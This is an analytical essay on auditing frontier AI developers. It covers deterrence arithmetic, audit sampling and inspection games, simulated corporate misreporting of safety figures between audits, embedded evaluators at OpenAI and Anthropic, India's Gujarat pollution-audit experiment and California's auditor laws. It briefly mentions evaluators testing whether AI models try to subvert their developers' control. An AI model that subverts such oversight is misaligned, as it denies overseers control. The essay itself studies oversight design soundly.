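The fines in the American state laws would hardly deter a large developer on their own, but a company can lose much more in a suit like Bonta's against OpenAI. He relies on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, so SB 53's $1 million ceiling doesn't limit the case. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm allegedly caused by its chatbot.

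Making a company give up its profits from a violation ties its loss to its gain, but that isn't enough to deter it. A company that only has to return what it gained ends up no worse off than if it had complied, and it keeps the money if it isn't caught. To be deterred, it must stand to lose more than it gained.

Tarn gains $50 million from releasing a week early and has a 4 percent chance of getting caught, so its total loss if caught would have to exceed $1.25 billion to outweigh the gain. That is the profit from 25 such weeks, so a court order that delayed its next model by six months could be enough. A scandal that drove away major customers and the researchers who build its models could also be enough. These losses are plausible for a frontier developer, but they are hard to predict, and a company might decide that the public will forget a scandal.

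The chance of exposure doesn't depend on audits alone. Bonta stressed that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a victim, an employee or a journalist exposes Tarn's violation independently of any audit. Tarn's overall chance of getting caught then rises from 4 percent to 13.6 percent, and a loss of about $370 million is enough to deter it. Victims of a cyberattack have strong reason to complain, but a capability test that Tarn kept to itself has no victims, so its exposure outside an audit would depend mainly on whether someone who knew about it decided to talk.

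## How to spend a small audit budget

A regulator with a small audit budget has to decide how many of a developer's activities to examine, how closely, and how to choose them. It must also decide whether to send auditors on visits or station them at the company.

### More checks or deeper ones

Suppose Tarn has promised to maintain 20 safety controls, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks and a rule that two managers approve each release. One of the controls is broken and stays broken for years. Each year an auditor draws *m* of the *n* controls by lot. If the broken one is among them, the auditor notices with probability *d*. The chance of catching the defect within *c* yearly audits is

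1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)^*c*

Suppose one of a developer's 20 controls (*n*) is broken, and each year an auditor examines 8 of them (*m*), chosen at random. The auditor has a 40 percent chance of examining the broken control and, if that happens, an 80 percent chance (*d*) of catching the defect. The detection rate for the whole audit is therefore *dm*/*n*, or 32 percent a year. Over three years, the chance of catching the defect is 69 percent.

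The formula assumes that the defect persists, that the auditor draws a new sample each year, and that each examination has an independent chance of finding the defect. If the auditor's method always finds 80 percent of defects and never finds the rest, the chance of finding the defect within three years falls to 63 percent, and no number of audits can raise it above 80 percent.

Drawing controls at random from the full list each year also wastes effort, because the auditor may examine one control twice and never reach another. An auditor who worked through the list in order would reach every control within three years and have an 83 percent chance of catching the defect. But Tarn would then know that a control examined this year would not be examined next year, and could let it lapse.

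Because *d* and *m* are multiplied, a 10 percent increase in either has the same effect, so the regulator should buy whichever is cheaper. Examining a ninth control raises the yearly chance from 32 to 36 percent, and so does raising *d* from 0.8 to 0.9 across the original eight. With eight controls, improving *d* can raise the chance to at most 40 percent, while examining all 20 controls with a *d* of 0.8 raises it to 80 percent.

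The best audit depth depends on how well the defect is hidden. The table shows three ways to spend 80 working days on Tarn's 20 controls, with invented values of *d*.

| Days per control | Controls examined | Yearly chance of catching a careless defect | Yearly chance of catching a hidden defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 40% (*d* = 0.5) | 4% (*d* = 0.05) |
| 10 | 8 | 32% (*d* = 0.8) | 8% (*d* = 0.2) |
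| 20 | 4 | 19% (*d* = 0.95) | 14% (*d* = 0.7) |

Many quick checks work best for finding careless defects, which an auditor can often spot by reading the paperwork. A defect that Tarn has concealed may show up only when someone compares raw logs with the published report, and in that case it is better to examine a few controls thoroughly.

### Choosing what to examine

The auditor can give some controls a higher chance of examination than others. Suppose eight of the 20 controls look risky and each has a 15 percent chance of being broken, while the other 12 each have a 5 percent chance. On average, 1.8 controls are broken. The auditor can examine eight of the 20 controls and notices 80 percent of the defects in those examined.

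| Which eight controls | Accidental defects found per audit, on average | Chance of catching one deliberate violation, placed where checks are rarest |
|---|---|---|
| Eight by lot from all 20 | 0.58 | 32% |
| All eight risky ones | 0.96 | 0% |
| Six of the risky ones and two of the others, by lot | 0.80 | 13% |

Targeting finds the most accidental violations, but if Tarn knows how the auditor chooses, it can safely break a rule on any control that looks harmless. The mixed audit finds most of the accidental violations that targeting would, and Tarn can't be sure that any control will escape audit. The lottery within each group also lets the regulator estimate how common violations are. A regulator that suspects deliberate evasion should move closer to a pure lottery, at least where the possible violations are equally harmful.

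### Watching past violators more closely

A regulator can also use a company's record to decide how often to inspect it. In Winston Harrington's 1988 model, companies caught breaking a rule face more frequent inspections until they show that they are complying again. Harrington was trying to explain why most American firms seemed to obey pollution rules even though inspections and fines were rare.

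In a hypothetical industry of 100 developers, breaking a rule is worth $10 million a year, the fine is $20 million, and inspections never miss a violation. Each year the regulator inspects 10 percent of ordinary developers and 40 percent of those on a watch list. Any developer it catches goes on the list. When a listed developer passes an inspection, the regulator removes it from the list with a probability of 25 percent.

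Ordinary developers break the rule because their expected fine is only $2 million. A listed developer's expected fine is $8 million, which is still less than the gain, so a company that thought only about this year would also violate. But it would give up its chance to be released from the list and profit under lighter inspection. If the company values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, that chance is worth about $2.6 million a year. The company complies because this is more than the $2 million it would net by violating.

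Each year the regulator catches 10 percent of ordinary developers and releases 10 percent of listed ones, so the two groups settle at 50 each. Half of the industry complies, and the regulator carries out 25 inspections a year. If it spread those 25 inspections evenly, the expected fine would be $5 million and nobody would comply. To deter everyone with evenly spread inspections, it would need more than 50 a year.

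The scheme gets more compliance from a small fine by letting ordinary developers profit from violations. That may be tolerable for rules on minor pollution, but not for rules meant to prevent catastrophe. The scheme also depends on accurate inspections, since a violator on the list could otherwise pass and earn its release. Managers who expect to leave soon will care less about release.

In Illinois, every covered developer will have an audit every year, so a watch list could change how thorough the audits are but not how often they happen. For example, an auditor might examine four controls at an ordinary developer and 16 at one with a recent finding.

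### What audit games add

The basic inspection game has one developer and one rule to break. In newer models, the developer chooses which rules to break, or the auditor chooses how to divide its effort.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) models an organization, such as a hospital, that wants to catch insiders who misuse confidential records. The auditor commits to a probability of examining each possible violation, and the violator then picks the most profitable violation.

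For example, Tarn could gain $20 million by hiding a cyberattack test or $10 million by hiding a biology test. If caught, it loses the gain and pays $10 million. A single inspector can examine one of the two tests and always detects whether that test was hidden. If the inspector examines each test half the time, Tarn still makes an average profit of $5 million from hiding the cyber test. Examining the cyber test 60 percent of the time and the biology test 40 percent lowers the average profit from hiding either one to $2 million. No other split of one inspector's time makes Tarn's more profitable option worth less than that. Removing the profit would take about 1.17 inspectors, so a small increase in the budget could change Tarn's decision.

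Inspectors also have specialities. Blocki and colleagues prove that a random schedule can deliver any set of audit probabilities as long as the probabilities for each group of targets add up to no more than the number of inspectors able to examine targets in that group. If an agency has two inspectors who understand cyber tests and six such tests to check, the six probabilities can add up to at most 2. Each test then has, on average, at most a one in three chance of being checked, and employing more biologists would not change that.

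*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an auditor facing many people who may lie to get a larger payment. When lying and honesty are equally profitable, the model assumes that people do whatever is worst for the auditor. In one example, put into dollars, a person entitled to $1 can claim $2 and pays a $4 penalty if an audit exposes the lie. Honesty pays better if the auditor checks more than a quarter of the $2 claims, but at exactly a quarter, the person lies. The paper shows that such a game can have no best audit rate, because for any rate above a quarter, there is a slightly lower one that also works and costs less. In practice, the auditor should choose a rate slightly above the threshold, and the paper gives a fast method for getting as close to the optimum as desired.

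They also prove that the auditor gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before setting audit rates. This result assumes, among other things, so many claimants that no single claim changes the overall pattern of claims, so it may not hold for a dozen AI developers.

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, study laws that require companies to remove people's data from trained models on request. Thorough removal makes a model less accurate, and an auditor can only test for it statistically. The researchers prove that the auditor's optimal inspection rate can fall as deletion requests rise. With more requests, thorough removal reduces accuracy further, so the company removes data less thoroughly, and each test is then more likely to detect this. The auditor saves money in this case because compliance has got worse, so a regulator shouldn't treat a lower optimal rate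 as good news.

Lin and colleagues also prove that an auditor gets better value by announcing the level of inspection in advance than by keeping it secret. The reason is the same as in Maschler's work on commitment.

Announcing which subjects will get the most attention is riskier. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model an auditor who sees statistics about several kinds of harm, with random noise added to protect the people in the data. The auditor decides how accurate each statistic will be and how much follow-up it will get. The developer sees this plan and puts its safety work where the auditor will notice it. Burnat and Davidson consider two harms that are otherwise identical, but one is less visible to the auditor. They prove that the developer's response makes the auditor's blind spot strictly worse, provided that the auditor's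 measure gives the less visible harm at least as much weight as the other.

An auditor can benefit from dividing its attention unevenly when one harm matters more. In a worked example with three harms, each starting at 1, an even audit leads the developer to reduce all three to 0.84. An auditor that cares three times as much about the first harm instead gives it 60 percent of the follow-up and 80 percent of the accuracy budget. The developer then reduces that harm to 0.69 but the other two only to 0.95. The blind spot, weighted by importance, shrinks by about 17 percent, although the plain sum of the three harms rises slightly. A regulator that announces cyberattacks as its priority should expect developers to move some safety work from biology to cyberattacks.

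### Misreporting between audits

A company that reports regularly can also adapt its misreporting to the audit schedule. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure every six months for 12 rounds. For Tarn, the figure could be the share of test attacks that its filter blocks. In audited rounds, the auditor learns the true figure and flags the report if the gap between the two figures is larger than sampling error could explain. When the true share is about half, the allowed gap is 3.1 percentage points for a report based on 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for one based on 100.

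The benchmark has five reporting strategies. The last column shows the average number of rounds it took an auditor who checked every third round to catch each strategy.

| Strategy | What the company reports | Rounds before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The figure from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Drift | The true figure plus 5 points | 2.0 |
| Cherry-pick | The highest of five estimates of the figure | 2.7 |
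| Attrition | When the figure is below 40 percent, a sample of 100 instead of 1,000, plus 5 points | Never caught |
| OffAuditDrift | The truth in audited rounds, and 5 points extra in the others | Never caught |

One of five audit policies is to check every third round. Another is to check only the sixth round, and a third is to check four rounds picked at random. A fourth is to check every third round and also flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases. The fifth is to start with checks in the fifth and ninth rounds and switch to checking every round once a check shows a gap of more than four points.

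Burnat and Davidson prove that under a fixed schedule with this tolerance rule, a moderate misreport can escape detection in two ways. The company can misreport only in rounds that nobody audits, as in OffAuditDrift, or it can base the report on so few cases that the gap falls within the tolerance, as in Attrition. Auditing every round would prevent only the first.

The minimum of 500 cases caught Attrition at the first audit, though it would also flag a product that really had only 300 users. Adding audits after a suspicious gap cut the number of unaudited rounds in which Drift misled the public from eight to four. The extra audits didn't catch Attrition, because they applied the same wide tolerance. They also failed against OffAuditDrift, which never showed the auditor a gap that would trigger them.

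The random draw was useful only when the company didn't know the result. In the tests above, even the random schedule was public, so the company knew which four rounds to report honestly. Burnat and Davidson then kept the draw private and tested two simpler strategies. A company that always added 5 points was caught in all 30 simulated runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. One that guessed the four audit rounds and told the truth only in those was also caught every time, after 2.1 rounds on average. It could have escaped only by guessing all four correctly, a chance of one in 495.

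All of the data are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose the 5-point exaggeration and the tenfold cut in sample size to trigger the mechanisms they wanted to study. The simulated company isn't deterred by fines and doesn't learn from experience, so a cleverer strategy might do better against a private schedule. The results show how well particular tricks work against particular audit schedules, but not how often real companies use them.

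The benchmark and the work on commitment together suggest that a regulator should announce how often it audits and how it draws lots, but keep the result of each draw secret until the auditor arrives. Secrecy is hard to keep if auditors must give a developer weeks of notice to get access to its systems. The regulator should also require every reported score to be based on a minimum number of test questions.

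### Staying inside the company

Even a surprise visit covers only part of the year. If Tarn turns its monitoring off for four weeks and an auditor makes one surprise visit lasting a week, the visit has about a 10 percent chance of overlapping with the lapse. Someone who works there all year has a much better chance of noticing it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors in offices at power plants for this reason. Bank supervisors do similar work, often without an office at the bank. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such supervisors can read internal reports as they appear, question staff and legally require further documents. Assigning teams of that size to a dozen AI developers would take 180 to 240 people, many with skills that the developers are competing to hire.

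AI companies have begun to let in embedded evaluators, which are a smaller, voluntary version of this. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

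Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has started giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI's program began in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a limited task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of how models behave, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's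 researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. In the formula above, this means *d* is high and *m* is small. METR might find things that no periodic auditor would, but it would not see a violation in a different training run. OpenAI also knows which run METR is examining, just as the simulated company knew which rounds would be audited, so it could take more care there than elsewhere.

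The evaluators see less than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

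These limits matter most for secrets that only employees know. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator about a test that OpenAI never reported. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but not what it was. Mowshowitz thinks the program falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, but he still values it as work by credible evaluators that nobody forced OpenAI to allow.

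Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This is a sensible way to focus a small team, and it makes a passing result easier to interpret because readers know what the evaluators checked. But the audit then covers only what the developer has claimed. Evaluators would look for an unreported capability test only if the developer had claimed that its reports were complete.

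Embedding a few people takes far less staff time than bank-style supervision. Apollo's six people for four months come to two person-years, whereas a team of 15 to 20 supervisors spends 15 to 20 person-years annually on a single bank. Audits also incur computing costs, such as the $400,000 in model credits for METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, though not only in evaluation.

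### Growing too close to the company

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day learn how it operates, but they may also come to see its problems as the staff do. When a regulator begins to serve the industry it oversees, economists call this regulatory capture. Embedded evaluators may go easy on a company because they like their colleagues there, hope for a job or fear that a dispute would end their access. They are more exposed to this pressure than government inspectors because the company can decline to invite them back. Periodic auditors spend less time with the staff and are less likely to grow attached to them, though they may still want the next contract.

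Capture would lower *d* without visibly changing the audit. The evaluator would make the same number of visits and have the same access, but would accept more of the developer's explanations. The formula for repeated audits would overstate the chance of detection, since an evaluator who accepted an excuse in the first year would probably accept it again in the second.

Bank and nuclear regulators can guard against lenient supervision by moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and having other officials review their work. They can also have one team examine the same question at several companies, which makes an unusually lenient judgment easier to spot.

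Developers' worries about trade secrets may weaken this last defence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams and barring embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once. Fewer employees may speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague is watching. And if every developer has its own evaluators, their verdicts will be as hard to compare as those of the platform auditors in Europe. Letting an evaluator move to a rival after a waiting period would protect recent secrets and still allow some comparison.

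## Who pays the auditor and how that changes the findings

A violation gets into an audit report only if the auditor notices it and reports it. If Tarn's auditor notices 80 percent of violations but reports only half of those, *d* is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Skill and access help an auditor notice more violations, but the share of those it reports depends on what it stands to gain or lose.

Suppose Tarn chooses and pays its auditor, which earns $2 million a year in profit from the work and expects to keep it for another five years. Reporting the hidden test could cost the auditor that $10 million. Staying silent is risky only if someone else later discovers the test and blames the auditor. If the chance of that is 5 percent, the auditor's licence and reputation would have to be worth more than $200 million for reporting to be the more profitable choice. Many auditors would be honest anyway, but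 developers that want a lenient auditor can shop around for one.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing auditors' incentives changes what they report. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the regulator.

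The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

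The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery placed 233 of them in a reformed system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
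- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were called backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that backchecks were possible. The table compares the two groups at that point. The calculations in its last two rows use the published figures and assume that the backchecks were right and that auditors raised no false alarms.

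| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported (*d*) | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was over it | 34% | 8% |

Auditors reported about a third of violations under the old system and most of them under the reformed one, although the limits and the measuring equipment were the same. The exact percentages are uncertain because pollution changes from day to day and the researchers didn't choose the backchecked plants in the old system entirely at random.

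Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the share of readings the same firm reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower when it audited plants in the reformed system, so skill can't explain the difference.

### Readings just below the limit

The false reports clustered just under the limit, where a plant could pass without looking suspiciously clean. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system put 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but backchecks found only 19 percent in that range. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while backchecks found 59 percent.

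Pollution readings can cluster just below the legal limit for innocent reasons, since a plant may spend just enough on filters to comply. In Gujarat, the backchecks ruled this out because the true readings didn't cluster. An AI regulator that saw test scores clustered just below a danger threshold would need a similar check before accusing a developer of misreporting.

The reform reduced the clustering but didn't end it. Auditors in the reformed system still put 39 percent of plants in the range just below the particle limit, where backchecks found 14 percent.

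### What honest audits did to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, a unit based on how widely readings varied between plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

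The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The worst polluters had cleaned up, while plants slightly over the limit had changed little, probably because honest audits mattered most to plants that expected a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

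With fines as low as those in the American state laws, honest auditors might therefore expose AI developers' violations without preventing them.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately and gave every plant in the reformed group the whole package. But when the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, which suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been backchecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

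The parts probably depend on each other, so a legislature that adopted only one couldn't count on the same results. Without backchecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would be tempted to skip them.

The reform would also be harder to apply to AI. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions in a day, but checking an auditor's judgment that Tarn manages catastrophic risk well could take months. Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in the first year, far more than are now qualified to audit frontier developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, although this also gives the auditor and client more time to grow close.

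The reform also did not make plants submit their audits. In both groups, roughly 30 percent of plants submitted none in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for failing to submit.

### Paying auditors to catch violations

Gujarat's bonus rewarded accuracy, so an auditor could earn it at a clean plant as well as a dirty one. A simpler scheme would pay auditors a bounty for each violation they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to argue that bounties would eventually drive careful auditors out of the market.

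The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good methods, and the company it audits sees this decision before choosing how safely to behave. In the main example, auditors that invest catch 60 percent of unsafe companies and the others catch none. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart. Over time, auditors and companies copy the strategies of more successful peers, which makes the model evolutionary.

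Suppose careful auditing costs an extra $1 million per client and the bounty is $3 million. While companies are unsafe, a careful auditor collects $1.8 million on average and comes out $800,000 ahead. But companies with careful auditors learn to behave safely. The bounties then stop while the $1 million cost remains, so careless auditors make more money. As other auditors copy them, companies go back to unsafe behaviour. A bigger bounty doesn't help, because companies misbehave only when their auditor can't catch them.

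In the inspection game described earlier, some violations always continue, so the inspector has a reason to keep looking. The outcome is worse in Bova et al. because companies can see in advance how careful their auditor is.

An alternative is to pay every auditor and take the money back from any that fails to catch an unsafe company. If the payment is $1.2 million, a careful auditor with a well-behaved client keeps it and is $200,000 ahead after costs. If companies behave unsafely when their auditors are careless, careless auditors lose the payment, so careful auditing is more profitable as long as the payment exceeds its extra cost. But once companies are in the habit of behaving safely, a careless auditor can also keep the full $1.2 million, so some auditors stop investing in careful audits and unsafe behaviour returns for a while.

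The scheme works only if the government learns about violations that auditors missed. In the basic model, it always does. If it learned about only one in ten, a careless auditor would keep the payment 90 percent of the time, and the payment would have to exceed $10 million to justify $1 million of careful work. Bova et al. accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies itself. It would more easily notice that a model had attacked another company than that Tarn had quietly left out a test. Backchecks like Gujarat's could uncover some of the less visible violations.

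None of this comes from observing real auditors, and in the study the proposed scheme had weaker benefits with ten AI companies than with 50. The warning about bounties is still useful, partly because bounties also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations. Illinois has ruled out bounties by banning payments that depend on what the auditor finds.

### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, wants the government to license private organizations to judge whether AI is safe. The government would set the safety outcomes, and the licensed verifiers would work out how to test for them. Developers who chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this system would keep technical facts separate from political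 decisions.

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023, which they called a regulatory market. Developers would have to hire a private regulator, and the government would renew that regulator's licence only if its clients met public targets. Hadfield and Clark expect competition between private regulators to produce better and cheaper ways of testing advanced AI.

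In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl expects competition among auditors to reward speed and low prices. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. The agencies had government certification, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival, whereas they would have lost market share immediately if they had turned away business.

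Scholl also doubts that customers would demand strict verifiers. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire codes because a fire could hurt them. A company that buys an AI model may prefer a lenient verifier, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

Evidence beyond the crisis suggests that who pays a rating agency affects its ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

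Supporters of licensed verifiers could reply that losing a licence would be a much harsher penalty than the rating agencies faced. After the Enron scandal, clients abandoned the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen. But as Scholl points out, governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. A state with only three or four qualified AI verifiers might be equally reluctant to close one.

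A developer whose customers distrust it might pay extra for a strict verifier, because a good reputation is worth money. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged more even under Gujarat's old system, but this wasn't enough to prevent widespread false reporting.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. In Gujarat, auditors competed for an accuracy bonus even though a lottery had assigned their clients, so random assignment may leave room for some competition. A regulator could also give more clients to the verifiers with the best records. Both approaches require a measure of accuracy, which AI audits don't yet have.

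### California's independence rules

The two auditor laws California passed in 2026 partly follow Fathom's plan. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of that bill, which creates the voluntary verification organizations. AB 1405 creates the auditor register and has more detailed rules on independence.

According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while auditing it. Auditors must also refuse an audit if a financial, business or other relationship with the company could reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes for a job at the company can write a favorable report and apply once the audit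 ends. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from the law's independence standards.

The summary mentions no rule about who chooses or pays the auditor. If an ordinary fee doesn't count as a conflict of interest, Tarn can still hire the auditor it expects to be most lenient, and that auditor can lose Tarn's business by reporting a violation. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors could keep a client only for a limited time and could be decertified for dishonesty, but neither rule stopped the false reports.

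AB 1405 could still make it riskier for auditors to hide problems. It forbids them to retaliate against employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing, and it lets anyone report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. In the example at the start of this section, with a 5 percent chance of exposure, an auditor gained financially from honesty only if its licence and reputation were worth more than $200 million. If whistleblowers raised that chance to 20 percent, the threshold would fall to $50 million.

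SB 813 leaves more to the criteria that the Government Operations Agency will set. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which wrote the bill, says verification organizations must remain independent of the companies they assess. That requirement could mean little more than AB 1405's rules, or it could limit how much of a verifier's income may come from one developer.

### What an audit is worth in court

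A verifier's incentives also depend on how valuable its approval is to the developer. In March 2025, SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill instead presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, though an injured person could try to disprove it, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the law as passed, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

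Suppose a developer expects to lose $100 million in lawsuits over its model. If a certificate gave it immunity, the certificate would be worth $100 million however careless the auditor was, so the developer would have a strong incentive to choose the auditor most likely to approve it. A presumption of reasonable care would be worth less, since an injured person could use evidence of a careless audit to challenge it. Under the final law, a court can also consider how thorough the audit was. A lenient audit may therefore protect the developer less than a strict one, which gives it some reason to hire a good auditor.

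Weaker protection, however, gives developers less reason to have an audit at all, so SB 813 could end up with honest verifiers and few clients. Legislators could offer stronger protection only to developers that let the state choose the verifier. That would attract more developers without rewarding them for finding a lenient verifier.

### Public and private auditors

If private auditors are too eager to please their clients, a public agency could do the audits itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, to see when governments do this. The cases include aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts.

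One comparison of industries scored each on how serious and uncertain its risks were, how costly it was to verify safety, and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries that scored high on these measures and had only a few large companies. They were heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, for instance. Private auditors did most of the audits of radio devices and company accounts, where many more audits are needed and mistakes are usually less dangerous.

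From these cases, Stein and colleagues derive three steps for choosing an auditor. The first two are to ask whether the audit is critical enough to need someone the company didn't choose, and who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. The third is to pick the type of auditor that fits both answers. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that involve critical risks, sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could handle reviews of company governance, most security audits and simpler model tests, with public oversight. They roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for this.

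Stein and colleagues' study of nine cases shows how governments divide the work of auditing, but not which division catches more violations. They assume that a system works well when the type of auditor suits the industry's risks, and nine cases are too few to test that assumption. One of the cases is the EU's system for auditing online platforms, where private auditors have mostly checked procedures.

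Public auditors can perform badly too. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing, and New York City's department missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found in employers' bias audits. A public inspector doesn't lose a client by reporting a violation, but may lack time or expertise, or work for a government that wants to keep a large employer happy.

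Bova et al. also modelled a government regulator with the same detection rate as a careful private auditor. The regulator deterred more unsafe behaviour because it never became careless. But it also punished companies for taking risks when, under the model's assumptions, faster progress was worth the danger. Private auditors under the payment scheme did this less, because careful auditing stopped being profitable when it couldn't deter companies. This is an advantage only if some risks are worth taking. When Bova et al. added large harms to outsiders, excessive regulation became a minor concern.

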